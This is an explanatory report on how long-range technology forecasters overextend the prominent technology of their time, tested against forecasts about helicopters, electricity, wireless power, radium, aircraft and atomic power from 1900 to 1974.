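# How forecasters extrapolate the leading technology of their own time

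## What the pattern is and how to recognise it in a forecast

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and techniques people will have, how well these will work, what they will cost and how many people will use them. Most technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018). Those that look decades ahead have a reputation for mistakenly building the future around whichever technology is most prominent and moving fastest at the time (the era technology). The era technology was electricity around 1900, atomic power in the 1950s, and fast travel and spaceflight in the 1960s. In the 2020s it is artificial intelligence.

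In Nautilus' *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (2015), the journalist Tom Vanderbilt writes that forecasters take something salient today and assume it will play an outsized role later. Something is salient if it readily comes to mind and holds attention, whatever its real importance, and new machines are much more salient than old ones. Vanderbilt borrows an example from the historian David Edgerton, who pointed out that coal was a bigger source of power at the start of the twenty-first century than in 1900, though most people probably don't picture either date that way.

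### Four marks

In that form the claim is too loose to check. Nearly every forecast features some new technology, and there is nothing wrong with that. It becomes easier to check as four separate marks, each of which a reader can look for in the text of a forecast:

1. Prominence: the forecaster picks the most prominent technology of the day.
2. Bare rate: the forecaster carries that technology's recent rate of change forward and gives no reason why the rate should last.
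3. Takeover: the forecaster expects it to take over uses that other technologies serve.
4. Frozen rivals: the forecaster holds those other technologies still, as if nobody would improve them in the meantime.

The four marks are a working test devised for this report, and nobody has validated them. They describe only how a forecaster reasoned, so a forecast can have all four and still come true.

Trend extrapolation is a respectable method. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) describes it as fitting a line or curve to past data and then extending it. Success depends on picking a suitable curve, so the bare-rate mark applies to a forecaster who extends a trend with no argument for the curve. Such an argument could be a known distance to a physical limit or a test of the same method on older data.

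In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Calling the trend a law gave no reason to expect it to continue. Adams later extended the law to thought itself, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

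### The personal helicopter of 1951

The February 1951 issue of Popular Mechanics is a good short test case. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* describes the cover, on which a man in a hat and overcoat pushes a little yellow helicopter into his suburban garage while a red one hovers over the neighbour's house. The magazine reported that virtually anybody could learn to fly the helicopter in two hours, that it was already "in production", and that its inventor, Stanley Hiller, would deliver to civilians as soon as the Korean War allowed. A passage reproduced in danwang.co's *Technological predictions* promises a two-seater small enough to land on a lawn, with ramjets (jet engines with no moving parts) that would burn anything from stove oil to aviation gasoline.

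The helicopter was prominent enough to fit the pattern, at least within transport. Time reported in 1951 that helicopters had lifted 1,700 wounded and stranded men off the Korean battlefield in eight months, and that the American military was spending about $300 million on 600 machines and on research. Two years later Time wrote that few machines had "so caught the national imagination", though the world still had fewer than 3,000 of them. Outside transport, the helicopter arguably fails that test, because atomic power was a bigger subject in 1951.

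Takeover is clear from the cover, where a helicopter takes the place of the car. By 1953, according to Time, city councils all over the United States had also accepted that helicopters would replace the DC-3 airliner on feeder routes and might supplement the suburban bus, and they were planning heliports. Frozen rivals also fits, because the suburb, the garage and the overcoat are unchanged from 1951, and none of the promises quoted above allows for better cars or better roads.

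Bare rate is the hardest mark to apply here. The magazine's case, as quoted, carries forward a military boom rather than a curve. Bell, a rival manufacturer, had tried to sell helicopters to commercial customers and lost money because it found too few buyers at $23,500 each. Hiller's very simple engine was an argument for a low price, but not for thinking that households would want what the army wanted. The forecast therefore shows three of the marks, one of them open to a minor objection, and the fourth only weakly.

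The machine behind the story was the Hiller Hornet, whose history is told in the helicopter magazine Vertical. It had first flown in August 1950, and the company soon had three prototypes flying. Hiller was producing a different model, the 360, for the military. In the same year, Time judged that the Hornet was still a long way from commercial production. The army and navy received their first Hornets in late 1954 and withdrew them within a year because of their short range, heavy fuel consumption and the way they descended without power. The civil aviation authority never certified the Hornet, and Hiller gave up on selling it to the public after building 25.

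### Performance, cost and use

The Hornet, a two-seat helicopter that fitted into an ordinary garage and cruised at 70 miles an hour, was flying in 1951, so on one reading the forecast was correct on the day it appeared. It was wrong about what the machine would cost and how many people would own one. Forecasters often fail to distinguish three quantities. Peak performance is the best result anyone has achieved with a technology on some measure, such as top speed. Cost is what a buyer pays for the machine and for each hour or mile of using it. Extent of use is how many people have the technology, or what share of some job it does.

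The cost figures for helicopters were discouraging, and some of them were public. Sikorsky's first commercial model cost almost $50,000, which Time said dismayed those who dreamed of a helicopter in every garage. Hiller's own standard model sold for about $22,000. For the Hornet he talked of $2,500 in quantity production, while Vertical gives a design price of $5,000. The Hornet could burn cheap stove oil, but it used about 50 gallons an hour, which at cruising speed is 1.4 miles to the gallon and would have emptied its 37-gallon tank in about 45 minutes.

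Figures on extent of use are better for the family aeroplane than for the helicopter, and American Heritage collects them. A 1945 Saturday Evening Post study predicted between three and fifteen million personal planes after the war. The more cautious Civil Aeronautics Administration expected 400,000 to two million by the end of the first decade of peace. Americans bought 33,254 in 1946, a record. Sales then fell by half in 1947 and by half again in 1948, and around 1980 the entire fleet was still below 100,000. Reasonable aeroplanes were on sale, including the Ercoupe, an all-metal two-seater that resisted spins, which Macy's stocked in New York. But an aeroplane that flies well can still be a poor way to get to work. *The Flying Car Concept, 1951* gives energy use per passenger and the difficulty of managing the traffic as the main reasons why flying cars are unlikely to spread, even where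 they are technically feasible, and a chart of top speeds would show neither.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a statistical model to historical data on 53 technologies, starting from the observation that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a rate that depends on the technology. A forecaster with a good cost trend therefore has some basis for predicting future costs, but needs a further argument to predict how much the technology will be used.

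Scholars merge the three quantities too, sometimes for good reason. *Toward a new AI winter?*, a 2026 paper on boom-and-bust cycles, uses a single variable in its growth model that may stand for performance, production volume or demand. This is harmless in a general model of growth, but it becomes a problem when someone measures a rise in performance and uses the same curve to infer a rise in demand.

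### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal period. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double at its current rate. If the doubling time is constant, the curve never becomes vertical, so Adams's straight line to infinity would have needed doubling times that kept shrinking.

Many things that grow exponentially at first do not keep doing so. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes the usual alternative, logistic growth, with two numbers. The growth rate produces near-exponential growth at the start, and the capacity sets the maximum. The resulting curve is called an S-curve because it looks like a stretched letter S. The level at which it flattens is its ceiling, or asymptote.

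Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double about every ten years. One keeps doubling, while the other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Steady doubling | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 60 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 80 | 256 | 72.1 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 91.2 |

At year 20 the two curves differ by about 3 per cent, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. By year 100 they differ by a factor of eleven. Someone who extends the doubling from year 20 has described the past correctly. Whether anyone could have estimated the ceiling from those early points is a separate, harder question.

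Forecasters who accept that every technology flattens can still expect continued growth. Several technologies may serve the same function in succession, such as moving people fast, each with its own S-curve. An envelope curve is drawn over the whole series, and the encyclopedia entry *Forecasting, Technological* describes it in terms of successive generations, each improving on its predecessor. In the numerical example, a second technology with a ceiling of 1,000 might take off as the first levels out near 100, and the envelope would keep climbing. Fisher and Severini report a similar view from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that individual technologies reach a plateau while a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, keeps overall progress exponential.

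An envelope forecast therefore also assumes that someone will invent the successor and that people will adopt it. Kurzweil justifies this by arguing that each technology builds on those before it. A long run of past successions is some evidence for another, though how much is debatable. Americans of the early twentieth century had watched trolleys replace horsecars and automobiles replace bicycles, and American Heritage describes how readily they concluded that flying machines would come next. Like envelope forecasters, they extrapolated from a good record of successions, but the family aeroplane did not arrive.

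### Why famous failures prove little

Lists of failures like this one are nearly worthless as evidence for the pattern, though they are the evidence usually given, because long-range forecasts fail so often anyway. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* cites a study by Fye and coworkers in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. If that rate is typical, someone could compile a long list of failed forecasts about the leading technologies of their time even if those forecasts did no worse than forecasts about anything else.

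Testing the claim requires separate counts of right and wrong forecasts, both for the leading technologies of the forecasters' time and for other technologies. The Popular Mechanics predictions discussed on danwang.co can provide one example of each of the four kinds.

| | Came true | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Era technology | Video calling (1940) | Personal helicopters (1951) |
| Other technology | Frozen meals (1947) | Sawdust flour in cookie dough (1962) |

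The claim is that forecasters go wrong more often about the leading technology of their time than about other things, so memorable failures such as personal helicopters are not enough to establish it. Suppose each row contains 100 forecasts. If 80 fail in both rows, there is no pattern. If 80 fail in the top row, which covers the leading technology, and only 40 fail in the bottom row, the difference supports the claim.

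Actual counts of how forecasts turned out are hard to find. The blogger at danwang.co has the impression that most of the Popular Mechanics predictions from before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except in communications. If so, a forecast's date and field matter a good deal, however prominent its subject. But the predictions come from a picture book, *The Wonderful Future that Never Was*, which the blogger concedes is not systematically rigorous. Scored lists, such as Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, are much better evidence because the scorer has to mark the successes and the dull entries too.

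Judges can still disagree about how to score a list of forecasts. Video calling belongs in the top row only if television was the era technology of 1940, and another judge might choose aircraft. Judges have to choose the era technology before looking at the outcomes, or they will tend to remember the technologies that disappointed as the "era technologies". They also have to decide which quantity they are scoring, since the Hornet passes on performance but fails on use.

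Forecasts can also be too low. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to decarbonisation. Each "failed" cell should therefore record whether the forecast was too high or too low. The table omits misses where no forecast was made, such as the Popular Mechanics forecasters' failure to foresee mobile phones or the internet.

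The car shows why the "came true" column matters. Around 1980, American Heritage counted about two-thirds as many personal aircraft as there were cars on American roads in 1907, the year before Ford introduced the Model T. Someone who predicted in 1907 that every garage would have a car would have been right, despite having about as little evidence as the cover artist of 1951.

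## Electricity, wireless and aircraft in forecasts from 1890 to 1950

In December 1900 the civil engineer John Elfreth Watkins Jr. published a page of forecasts for 2001 in the Ladies' Home Journal, a leading American women's magazine. Much of the page is about electricity, the leading technology of the time, but Watkins also covered food, spelling, farm animals and the height of Americans. His list can therefore be used to compare forecasts about the leading technology with forecasts about other things, which collections of famous failures do not allow.

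*What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (Watkins, 1900) draws on interviews with "the wisest and most careful men" in American science, each of whom spoke about his own field. The full text has 28 headed items and is transcribed in a blogger's *Predictions from 1900* (Playing in the World Game). The table sorts the items by the technology each mainly depends on. "Came true" means the main claim held by 2001, chiefly in the United States. "Partly" means it held only in part or in a changed form.

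| Main technology | Came true | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric communication | Telegraphed photographs; seeing around the world; telephones around the world; opera by telephone | – | – |
| Electric power, heat and rays | – | Ready-cooked meals from electric kitchens; no coal for heating or cooking; trains at 150 mph; drugs through the skin and rays that show the organs | Electric ships to England in two days; vegetables grown by electricity |
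| Motors, aircraft and weapons | Aerial warships and forts on wheels | No streetcars; automobiles cheaper than horses | Airships unable to compete for passengers or freight |
| Piped air and pneumatic tubes | – | Hot and cold air from spigots | Shop deliveries by tube |
| Breeding, pests and food | – | No food exposed in shops; oranges in Philadelphia | No mosquitoes or flies; no wild animals; strawberries like apples; peas like beets; black, blue and green roses |
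| People and institutions | – | Taller, longer-lived Americans; simplified spelling and the spread of English; free education | 350 to 500 million Americans; everybody walks ten miles |

Of the ten electrical items, four came true, four partly came true and two failed. Of the other eighteen, one came true, eight partly came true and nine failed. On this list, forecasts about electricity, the leading technology of the time, did better than the rest, whereas the supposed pattern is that they do worse. The marks are rough, no independent judge has checked them, and there are only 28 items. Still, reversing the result would require removing the communication forecasts, whose marks are the hardest to dispute.

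### Electric signals and electric power

The four clear successes among the electrical forecasts are all about communication. Watkins expected newspapers to print colour photographs of a battle in China within an hour. People were already telegraphing photographs over short distances. He expected American theatre audiences to watch European coronations on a screen, with sound. He also expected a husband in the middle of the Atlantic to be able to talk to his wife in Chicago without an operator's help.

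Watkins got some details wrong. Open Culture's *Futurist from 1901 Describes the World of 2001* (2020) points out that people now send photographs from their phones rather than by telegraph. Watkins also imagined musicians in New York pressing electric keys to play instruments in San Francisco, which recordings and broadcasts presumably made pointless. But these are small errors for a forecast covering a hundred years. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) remarks that marvels look inevitable once they have arrived, so a forecaster gets little credit for foreseeing them. That may be one reason lists of old forecasts contain so many failures.

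Watkins did much worse when electricity had to move or heat something. He expected fast ships to cross the Atlantic in two days, riding above the waves on runners, with jets of air underneath to reduce friction and electric propellers turning in both the water and the air. In a storm they would dive and wait for better weather. Engineers later built hovercraft, which ride on a cushion of air, but nobody built a liner that crossed the Atlantic in two days. On the farm, he expected electric currents in the soil to make plants grow bigger and faster and to kill weeds. This did not become a way of growing vegetables, but greenhouse growers do use electric lamps and heating cables, which Watkins also mentioned, so a generous judge might move that item to "partly".

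The electric kitchen is more instructive because he was right about nearly all the machines but wrong about where people would use them. He listed many appliances, including electric stoves, coffee-grinders, egg-beaters, potato-mashers, dish-washers and dish-dryers. He put them in large central "laboratories", which would cook for private houses, deliver the food by pneumatic tube or automobile wagon, and take back the dirty dishes. He expected that having one's own cook and buying one's own food would become an extravagance. Instead, people put the appliances in their own kitchens, which made it easier to keep cooking at home.

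Watkins thought that electricity from rivers and tides would become so much cheaper than coal that nobody would heat or cook with coal. By 2001 very few American households did, but they still depended on it because power stations burned coal to make about half of the country's electricity. The change was also slow, and even factories took decades to switch to electric motors.

### Tesla and wireless power

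Wireless was the newest branch of electricity in 1900, and the inventor Nikola Tesla made both a very good forecast about it and a very bad one. In the good one, published in Popular Mechanics in 1909, he wrote that people all over the world would one day send messages to their friends with a simple hand-held device, according to Mind Matters' *What Goes Right and Wrong When We Predict a High-Tech Future*.

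Tesla was confident that he could send power without wires. In a 1900 magazine essay quoted in *Wireless Electricity* (1900), he admitted that he had not yet transmitted an industrially useful amount of energy over a great distance, but he had operated several model plants and considered the practicability of the system "thoroughly demonstrated". *Sensational Announcements from Nikola Tesla* (1900), published that June, compares the essay with the wildest things that newspaper reporters had attributed to him. *Wireless Power Transmission* (1904) reports that almost four years later Tesla had made little progress but was as convinced as ever. In *Wireless Power*, Winans (1912) told readers of the New-York Tribune that Tesla had "perfected a practical system" that would eventually revolutionise industry, but no industry has ever run on it.

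Transmitting power requires more energy to arrive than transmitting messages does. A radio receiver has its own power supply and only needs to detect a pattern, whereas a motor needs the energy itself. Someone might still have expected the two technologies to develop together, since messages and power both travel as electrical disturbances.

If a station radiates a million watts evenly in all directions, then 100 kilometres away the power is spread over a sphere of about 126 billion square metres, which leaves about eight millionths of a watt per square metre. That is enough for a radio but not for a motor. Tesla thought he had a way round the problem. Winans describes Tesla's great discovery as a bolt of lightning that passed through the earth and came back with undiminished force. If the earth had really carried power that well, the forecast might have been reasonable, but small model plants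 could not show that it would do so over long distances.

The same confusion appears in Arthur Brehmer's 1910 German collection of forecasts, *Die Welt in hundert Jahren* (*The World in a Hundred Years*). The Irish Times' *Magic of mobile phones and Wi-Fi foreseen 100 years ago* describes the book as a runaway success and reports that Brehmer commissioned experts to write about their own fields. In *The Wireless Century*, Sloss argued that people would be able to do wirelessly whatever they could already do by wire. For communication, this was an excellent guide. Sloss expected everyone to carry a pocket telephone and to be reachable on a mountain, a train or a submarine. Company directors would hold a legal meeting from four different places and sign documents on the spot. A bride in New York would choose a replacement wedding dress from Paris by watching models on a screen.

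Sloss applied the same rule to power. His story opens with an aeroplane over Antarctica that flies on energy from a ship's generator and lands when the generator breaks down. He thought doctors might cure a whole city of an epidemic by sending an electric wave over it, and he expected heat waves to end winter. He acknowledged that wireless waves spread and weaken like ripples from a stone thrown into water, and that sending them only to the intended receiver was a problem still far from solved. But his evidence looked good at the time. People had held wireless telephone conversations over 400 or 500 miles, and someone had set a string of barges moving by wireless.

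He was also sure about the social consequences. Cheque forgery would end, because the bank would see each customer sign. Criminals could not escape across the ocean, because ships would receive their photographs. Husbands and wives would always be able to see each other, which would bring on a golden age of love. Video calls are now common, but they have not ended bank fraud.

### The expectations for radium

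Everard Hustler, another contributor to Brehmer's book, thought the coming century would belong to radium, which Marie and Pierre Curie had discovered in 1898. According to Marginal Revolution's *Further German predictions about 2010* (2010), he predicted that tuberculosis patients would receive radium injections and inhale radioactive air through pipes, with cloths tied tightly around their heads to stop it escaping. He also predicted that a hostile airship could bring down Berlin's town hall with a radium beam. He thought such a weapon would make war impossible because there would be no defence against it.

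He also expected radium to replace electric light. In a hundred years, he wrote, no city would have electric lighting, let alone gas. Builders would coat walls with pitchblende, the ore from which the Curies had extracted radium, and cover it with a substance that glowed under the radiation. The light would be mild, white and practically everlasting. He made this forecast, which replaced electricity with a newer discovery, within ten years of Watkins's prediction of electric kitchens.

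Hustler's forecast had some basis in fact. Radium releases far more energy than the same weight of any fuel, and he was right that scarcity and cost were obstacles to using it. But he underestimated how much it mattered that the energy comes out slowly. A gram of radium gives off heat at between a tenth and a fifth of a watt, so matching a 60-watt bulb would have taken several hundred grams, at a time when laboratories measured their stocks in fractions of a gram. Hustler also thought that living in the glow would be good for people. Doctors later treated tumours with radium, but it can also cause cancer.

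Of the four marks, his forecast clearly shows takeover. It also shows frozen rivals, since he made no allowance for better electric lamps. Bare rate fits less well, because there was no measured trend to carry forward. Like Tesla, Hustler started from experiments he believed had worked on a small scale, and he assumed that scaling them up would take only time and money. This reasoning closely resembles trend extrapolation. Both can go wrong because the forecaster has no argument that the thing will behave the same way when there is much more of it.

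It is harder to judge which technology was most prominent. Contributors to the same book were enthusiastic about radium, wireless and airships, and a reader in 1910 would have had trouble choosing one as the leading technology of the era. Asking specialists to write about their own fields probably made each subject look more important than it was.

### H. G. Wells and the rule-of-three sum

In *Anticipations*, Wells (1902) explained why he had stopped treating the future of London as "a sort of rule-of-three sum". The city's population had grown sevenfold in a hundred years, so he had assumed it would keep multiplying and had imagined the gigantic tenements and roofed streets that so many people would need.

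H. G. Wells based his forecast of city growth on how far people could travel to work. He assumed that most would spend at most an hour on the journey. If they walk, the city can extend about four miles from its centre and cover about 50 square miles. With horses, the limit is six to eight miles. A cheap suburban service at 30 miles an hour extends it to 30 miles, giving the city an area of more than 2,800 square miles. Faster transport would therefore allow crowded cities to spread out, and Wells expected Londoners of the year 2000 to have most of southern England as their suburb.

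He was right about the direction and gave a reason that readers could check, but his number was much too high. He thought New York would probably reach 40 million people, while The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* puts the metropolitan area's population at 19 million about a century later.

Wells was unusual in not assuming that railways would stay dominant. He called the steam engine on its rails the natural symbol of the nineteenth century, and complained that people born in a railway world expected to die in one. Motor vehicles in 1901 were clumsy, unreliable and smelly, but he expected trucks, motor buses and private cars that could cover 300 miles in a day. They would run on wide special roads, much like the motorways built decades later, with separate lanes for each direction and bridges where the routes crossed. The surface might be good asphalt, though he thought some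 entirely new material more likely. Railways would keep the heavy goods, such as coal and timber.

Elsewhere Wells returned to the habits he had criticised. The Paris Exhibition had a moving platform, and he proposed a similar system for London's underground tunnels, with seven platforms side by side, each going four miles an hour faster than the one before, so that the fastest would reach 28. He also noted that new steam-turbine ships had reached 34½ knots and then 41 miles an hour, and had little doubt that ships would reach 50 and even 60 miles an hour within a few years. He was simply extending the recent rise in speed, and passenger liners never got near 60. He was far too pessimistic about submarines. He could not imagine one doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea", yet German submarines threatened Britain's food supply sixteen years later.

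In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, reviewed the dozens of predictions in Wells's book. The Wilson Quarterly reports that he found about 80 per cent at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". These figures are remarkable for forecasts about a whole century, but they should probably be lower. According to the Wilson Quarterly's summary, Wells recognised the future of the aeroplane but relegated it to a footnote. In that footnote, Wells wrote that he thought flying would probably never seriously change transport.

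### Wise's count of American predictions

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions of technological change and its effects over those fifty years with what actually happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so.

The second part of that definition is generous, because a prediction "on its way" in 1976 may never come true. If any predictions were in that group, the proportion that had come true by then must be lower than the one reported. However, some predictions that looked like failures in 1976 may have come true since.

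Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field made no difference. This counts against the method of Watkins and Brehmer, who both assumed that the right person to ask about a technology was somebody who worked on it. It also fits the story of wireless power, since Tesla knew more about high-voltage electricity than almost anyone alive. Knowledge may still help forecasters, because experts may take on harder questions than other people, or too much enthusiasm for their own subject may offset their knowledge of what is possible. An overall comparison of accuracy cannot separate these explanations.

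Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change. So someone who doubts every new machine should not expect to forecast better than an enthusiast.

Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Watkins's kitchen and Sloss's honest bank customers show how this can happen. To predict an electric dish-washer, a forecaster needs to know roughly what motors can do, but to predict whether it will abolish the private kitchen, he also needs to know what people want, what else they could buy and what they will do with the time they save. Further examples from Popular Mechanics, collected on danwang.co, include scientists talking in 1926 of making food from coal and extracting fats from petroleum, and chemists trying in 1940 to make grass digestible so that people could sprinkle it on bread.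 The blogger thinks scientists overestimated how much anybody would want such products.

Wise's overall results combine the leading technologies of the period with the rest, so they cannot show whether forecasts about electricity were less accurate than forecasts about other subjects. Watkins's list is small, but it is more direct evidence on that question.

### From the airship to the family aeroplane

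Forecasters around 1900 expected too little of aircraft, and their successors expected too much. Watkins and Wells both wrote before they had seen a successful aeroplane. Watkins thought that airships would never compete with surface vehicles and ships for passengers or freight. Wells argued in his footnote that unusual motions make human beings giddy and that man "must come to earth to live". Both took flying much more seriously as a weapon. Watkins foresaw bombing and photography from the air, and Wells thought that the side which controlled the sky would win the war on the ground. Their military forecasts stand up well, but they were wrong about ordinary travel.

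A series of French picture cards from around 1900, *En l'an 2000* ("In the year 2000"), includes a station for flying taxis. Mind Matters describes a card on which a couple hail one, the man in spats with a cane and the woman with a parasol and an enormous feathered hat. The artists imagined a new form of transport but kept the fashions of their own time. The series contains hardly any hint of computers.

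It is unclear how many people saw the cards at the time. Mind Matters calls them popular, but according to WatchMojo's *Top 10 Predictions From 1900 That Were Right and Wrong*, those drawn by Jean-Marc Côté, one of the artists, never came out because the company that commissioned them went out of business. The cards were jokes as much as forecasts, but they show that the idea of everyday personal flight was older than the aeroplane.

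By the 1930s the idea of an aeroplane for ordinary families had government support. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, who ran the American federal office in charge of civil aviation, proposed a two-seater that would be easy to fly and cost about $700, roughly as much as a new car. He reasoned that manufacturers could reach that price if they built aeroplanes by the thousand, and that the public would buy thousands at that price. This reasoning was circular but not necessarily wrong, since Henry Ford had relied on much the same logic for the Model T. Vidal's office held a competition and bought experimental aircraft. Engineers made progress with simpler controls and with undercarriages that made landing easier, but nobody brought a suitable aeroplane to market for anything near $700.

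The Second World War revived hopes of a mass market for civilian aircraft and produced the forecasts that American Heritage collected. Sales reached a record in 1946, probably partly because the war had trained many pilots and stopped civilian production, which left a backlog of demand. Sales then slumped, and the total for 1946 to 1948 was only about 58,000 aircraft. Even if all of them had stayed in service, they would have been about a seventh of the Civil Aeronautics Administration's lowest forecast and 2 per cent of the Saturday Evening Post's.

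Besides being expensive, a family aeroplane would save no time over a car on a 50-mile journey. The car, averaging 40 miles an hour, takes 75 minutes. An aeroplane flying at 100 miles an hour covers the distance in 30 minutes, but the family also needs perhaps 15 minutes to reach the airfield, 15 to prepare and park the aircraft, and 15 to get from the other airfield to their destination, which brings the total to 75 minutes. Somebody in the family also has to have a pilot's licence. Over 300 miles the aeroplane would take half as long as the car in good weather, but few households make such a journey every week.

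Wells's remark about coming down to earth was therefore a poor forecast for airlines but quite a good one for private flying. Annual sales of family aeroplanes fell to a quarter of their peak in 1948, three years before Popular Mechanics pictured a helicopter in the suburban garage.

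## Atomic power in forecasts from 1945 to 1974

Radium could not light cities because it gives off its energy slowly and nobody can speed it up. Engineers can control the pace of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, because each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The first reactor produced 200 watts in Chicago in December 1942, and a reactor a million times as powerful started up less than two years later (Bodanski 2004, *Nuclear Power Development*).

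The atomic bomb made atomic power probably the most prominent technology in the world. Some forecasters expected small reactors to run cars, aircraft and household machines, and others expected electricity to become almost free. Government agencies forecast how many nuclear power stations there would be, and their figures can now be compared with the outcome.

In the American government's 1945 report on the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that a nuclear industry would probably grow slowly over many years, and that there was no immediate prospect of nuclear cars. He did see a good chance of nuclear power "for special purposes" within ten years, and the nuclear-powered submarine Nautilus went to sea in January 1955. Business Week was more optimistic in 1947. It put commercial atomic electricity about five years away, and reported that respected scientists privately expected it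 to provide nearly all the output of central power stations within 20 years. In 1967, 20 years later, nuclear stations produced less than 1 per cent of American electricity.

### Reactors in cars, aircraft and homes

After the Second World War, Newsweek surveyed the possible uses of atomic power, according to a short history by the NRC, which regulates American nuclear power. The magazine's examples were large power stations, atomic aeroplanes, rockets and cars, small power plants for individual homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer cool in summer and warm in winter. Of these, only the large power stations came into common use.

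By 1955 businessmen were putting dates and prices on household uses of atomic power. *When trying to predict the future, watch for 'dog poop'*, by Lorenz and Wright, quotes Alex Lewyt, the president of a vacuum cleaner company, who thought nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably exist in ten years. It also quotes Robert Ferry of the Institute of Boiler and Radiator Manufacturers, who said that combining a reactor with a home boiler was no longer a problem. He said the system would heat and cool the house, supply hot water and melt the snow on the drive for six years on about $300 worth of fissionable material. The paper gives no original source for either quotation, so the wording may not be exact. Nuclear plants now generate most of France's electricity, so vacuum cleaners there run largely on nuclear power supplied through the grid.

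David Sarnoff, who ran the electronics company RCA, took it for granted in a 1955 essay for Fortune magazine that ships, aircraft, locomotives and even cars would run on atomic fuel before 1980. He also expected atomic batteries to be commonplace by then. He was right about naval ships and icebreakers, but atomic batteries have had only a few special uses, such as in spacecraft. In 1958 Ford showed a scale model of an atomic car, the Nucleon, and suggested it might go 5,000 miles before needing a new reactor core. The Nucleon was a styling exercise, so it is weak evidence of what Ford's engineers expected.

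The nuclear aircraft was a much more serious effort. The American military spent about $1 billion on one between 1946 and 1961, when President Kennedy cancelled the project. A modified bomber carried a working reactor on test flights but flew on ordinary engines.

Shielding explains most of these failures. Anyone near a running reactor needs protection from its radiation, and a much smaller reactor still needs heavy shielding. Each layer of a given thickness halves the radiation that gets through, so cutting the reactor's power to a thousandth saves only about ten layers. The weight hardly matters in a power station, and a submarine can carry it, but it severely handicaps an aeroplane and makes a nuclear vacuum cleaner impractical. Submarines also had the most to gain, because a reactor needs no air and so let the crew stay under water for weeks.

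For engineers who wanted to dig with nuclear explosives, the problem was fallout. From 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, studied blasting a harbour in Alaska and a new canal across Central America. A test in Nevada in 1962 left a crater about 390 metres across and 100 metres deep. It also spread radioactive dust, and nobody built the harbour or the canal.

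### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". In a longer extract in TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, he also expected the end of great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. He gave no more specific date for the electricity than the lifetime of "our children".

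People still disagree about whether Strauss meant fission or fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the hydrogen bomb. Bodanski thinks there is a good chance that he meant fusion. Work on fusion power was secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have named it, and his son, a physicist, later said that this was what he meant. The son's testimony deserves some weight, but it came after the phrase had become an embarrassment. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, concludes in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss was probably predicting a fission utopia in the foreseeable future, but was speaking for himself. Strauss had told the writers that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, but that he would do so personally. Neither fission nor fusion has made electricity too cheap to meter.

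The AEC's official view was much more cautious. Three months before the speech, it told Congress that nuclear electricity might come down to about the cost of electricity from conventional fuels "within a decade or two". That was a good forecast, since nuclear power was the cheaper of the two in the United States for a time in the 1970s, according to Bodanski. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) adds that in late 1953 none of the AEC's main reactor programmes seemed likely to produce significant civilian power within the decade. In June 1956, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, Strauss called it foolish to start an all-out programme of atomic power stations just to beat the Soviet Union in a "kilowatt race". But he was attacking proposals for government financing, so his 1956 remarks are weak evidence of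 the prices he expected.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had just joined the AEC, made a similar forecast in a 1955 Fortune essay that was mostly about the dangers of technology. He thought that energy might be as free as air in a few decades, and that people would then use coal and oil mainly as raw materials for chemicals. He was more careful than Strauss, since he said only that this might happen, but his forecast has the same weakness.

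The weakness of these forecasts is that cheap fuel does not by itself make electricity cheap. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* describes an early belief that fuel's share of the cost of electricity would fall almost to zero. Even then, a station that costs $1,000 per kilowatt to build, with interest and repayment at 10 per cent a year, would have to earn $100 per kilowatt each year. If it runs at 65 per cent of its maximum, that is about 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour before the owner has paid for staff or wires. Ferry's $300 for the home boiler also covered only the fuel.

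### The official forecasts

Official forecasters mostly predicted capacity, the maximum output of all the power stations in operation. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the capacity of one large reactor. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm collected forecasts of what American nuclear capacity would be in 1980. Capacity that year was about 52 GW.

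| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1980 (GW) | Multiple of actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The earliest forecast was the most accurate, although it was too low. A forecast for 1980 made in 1962 was more accurate than one made in 1974.

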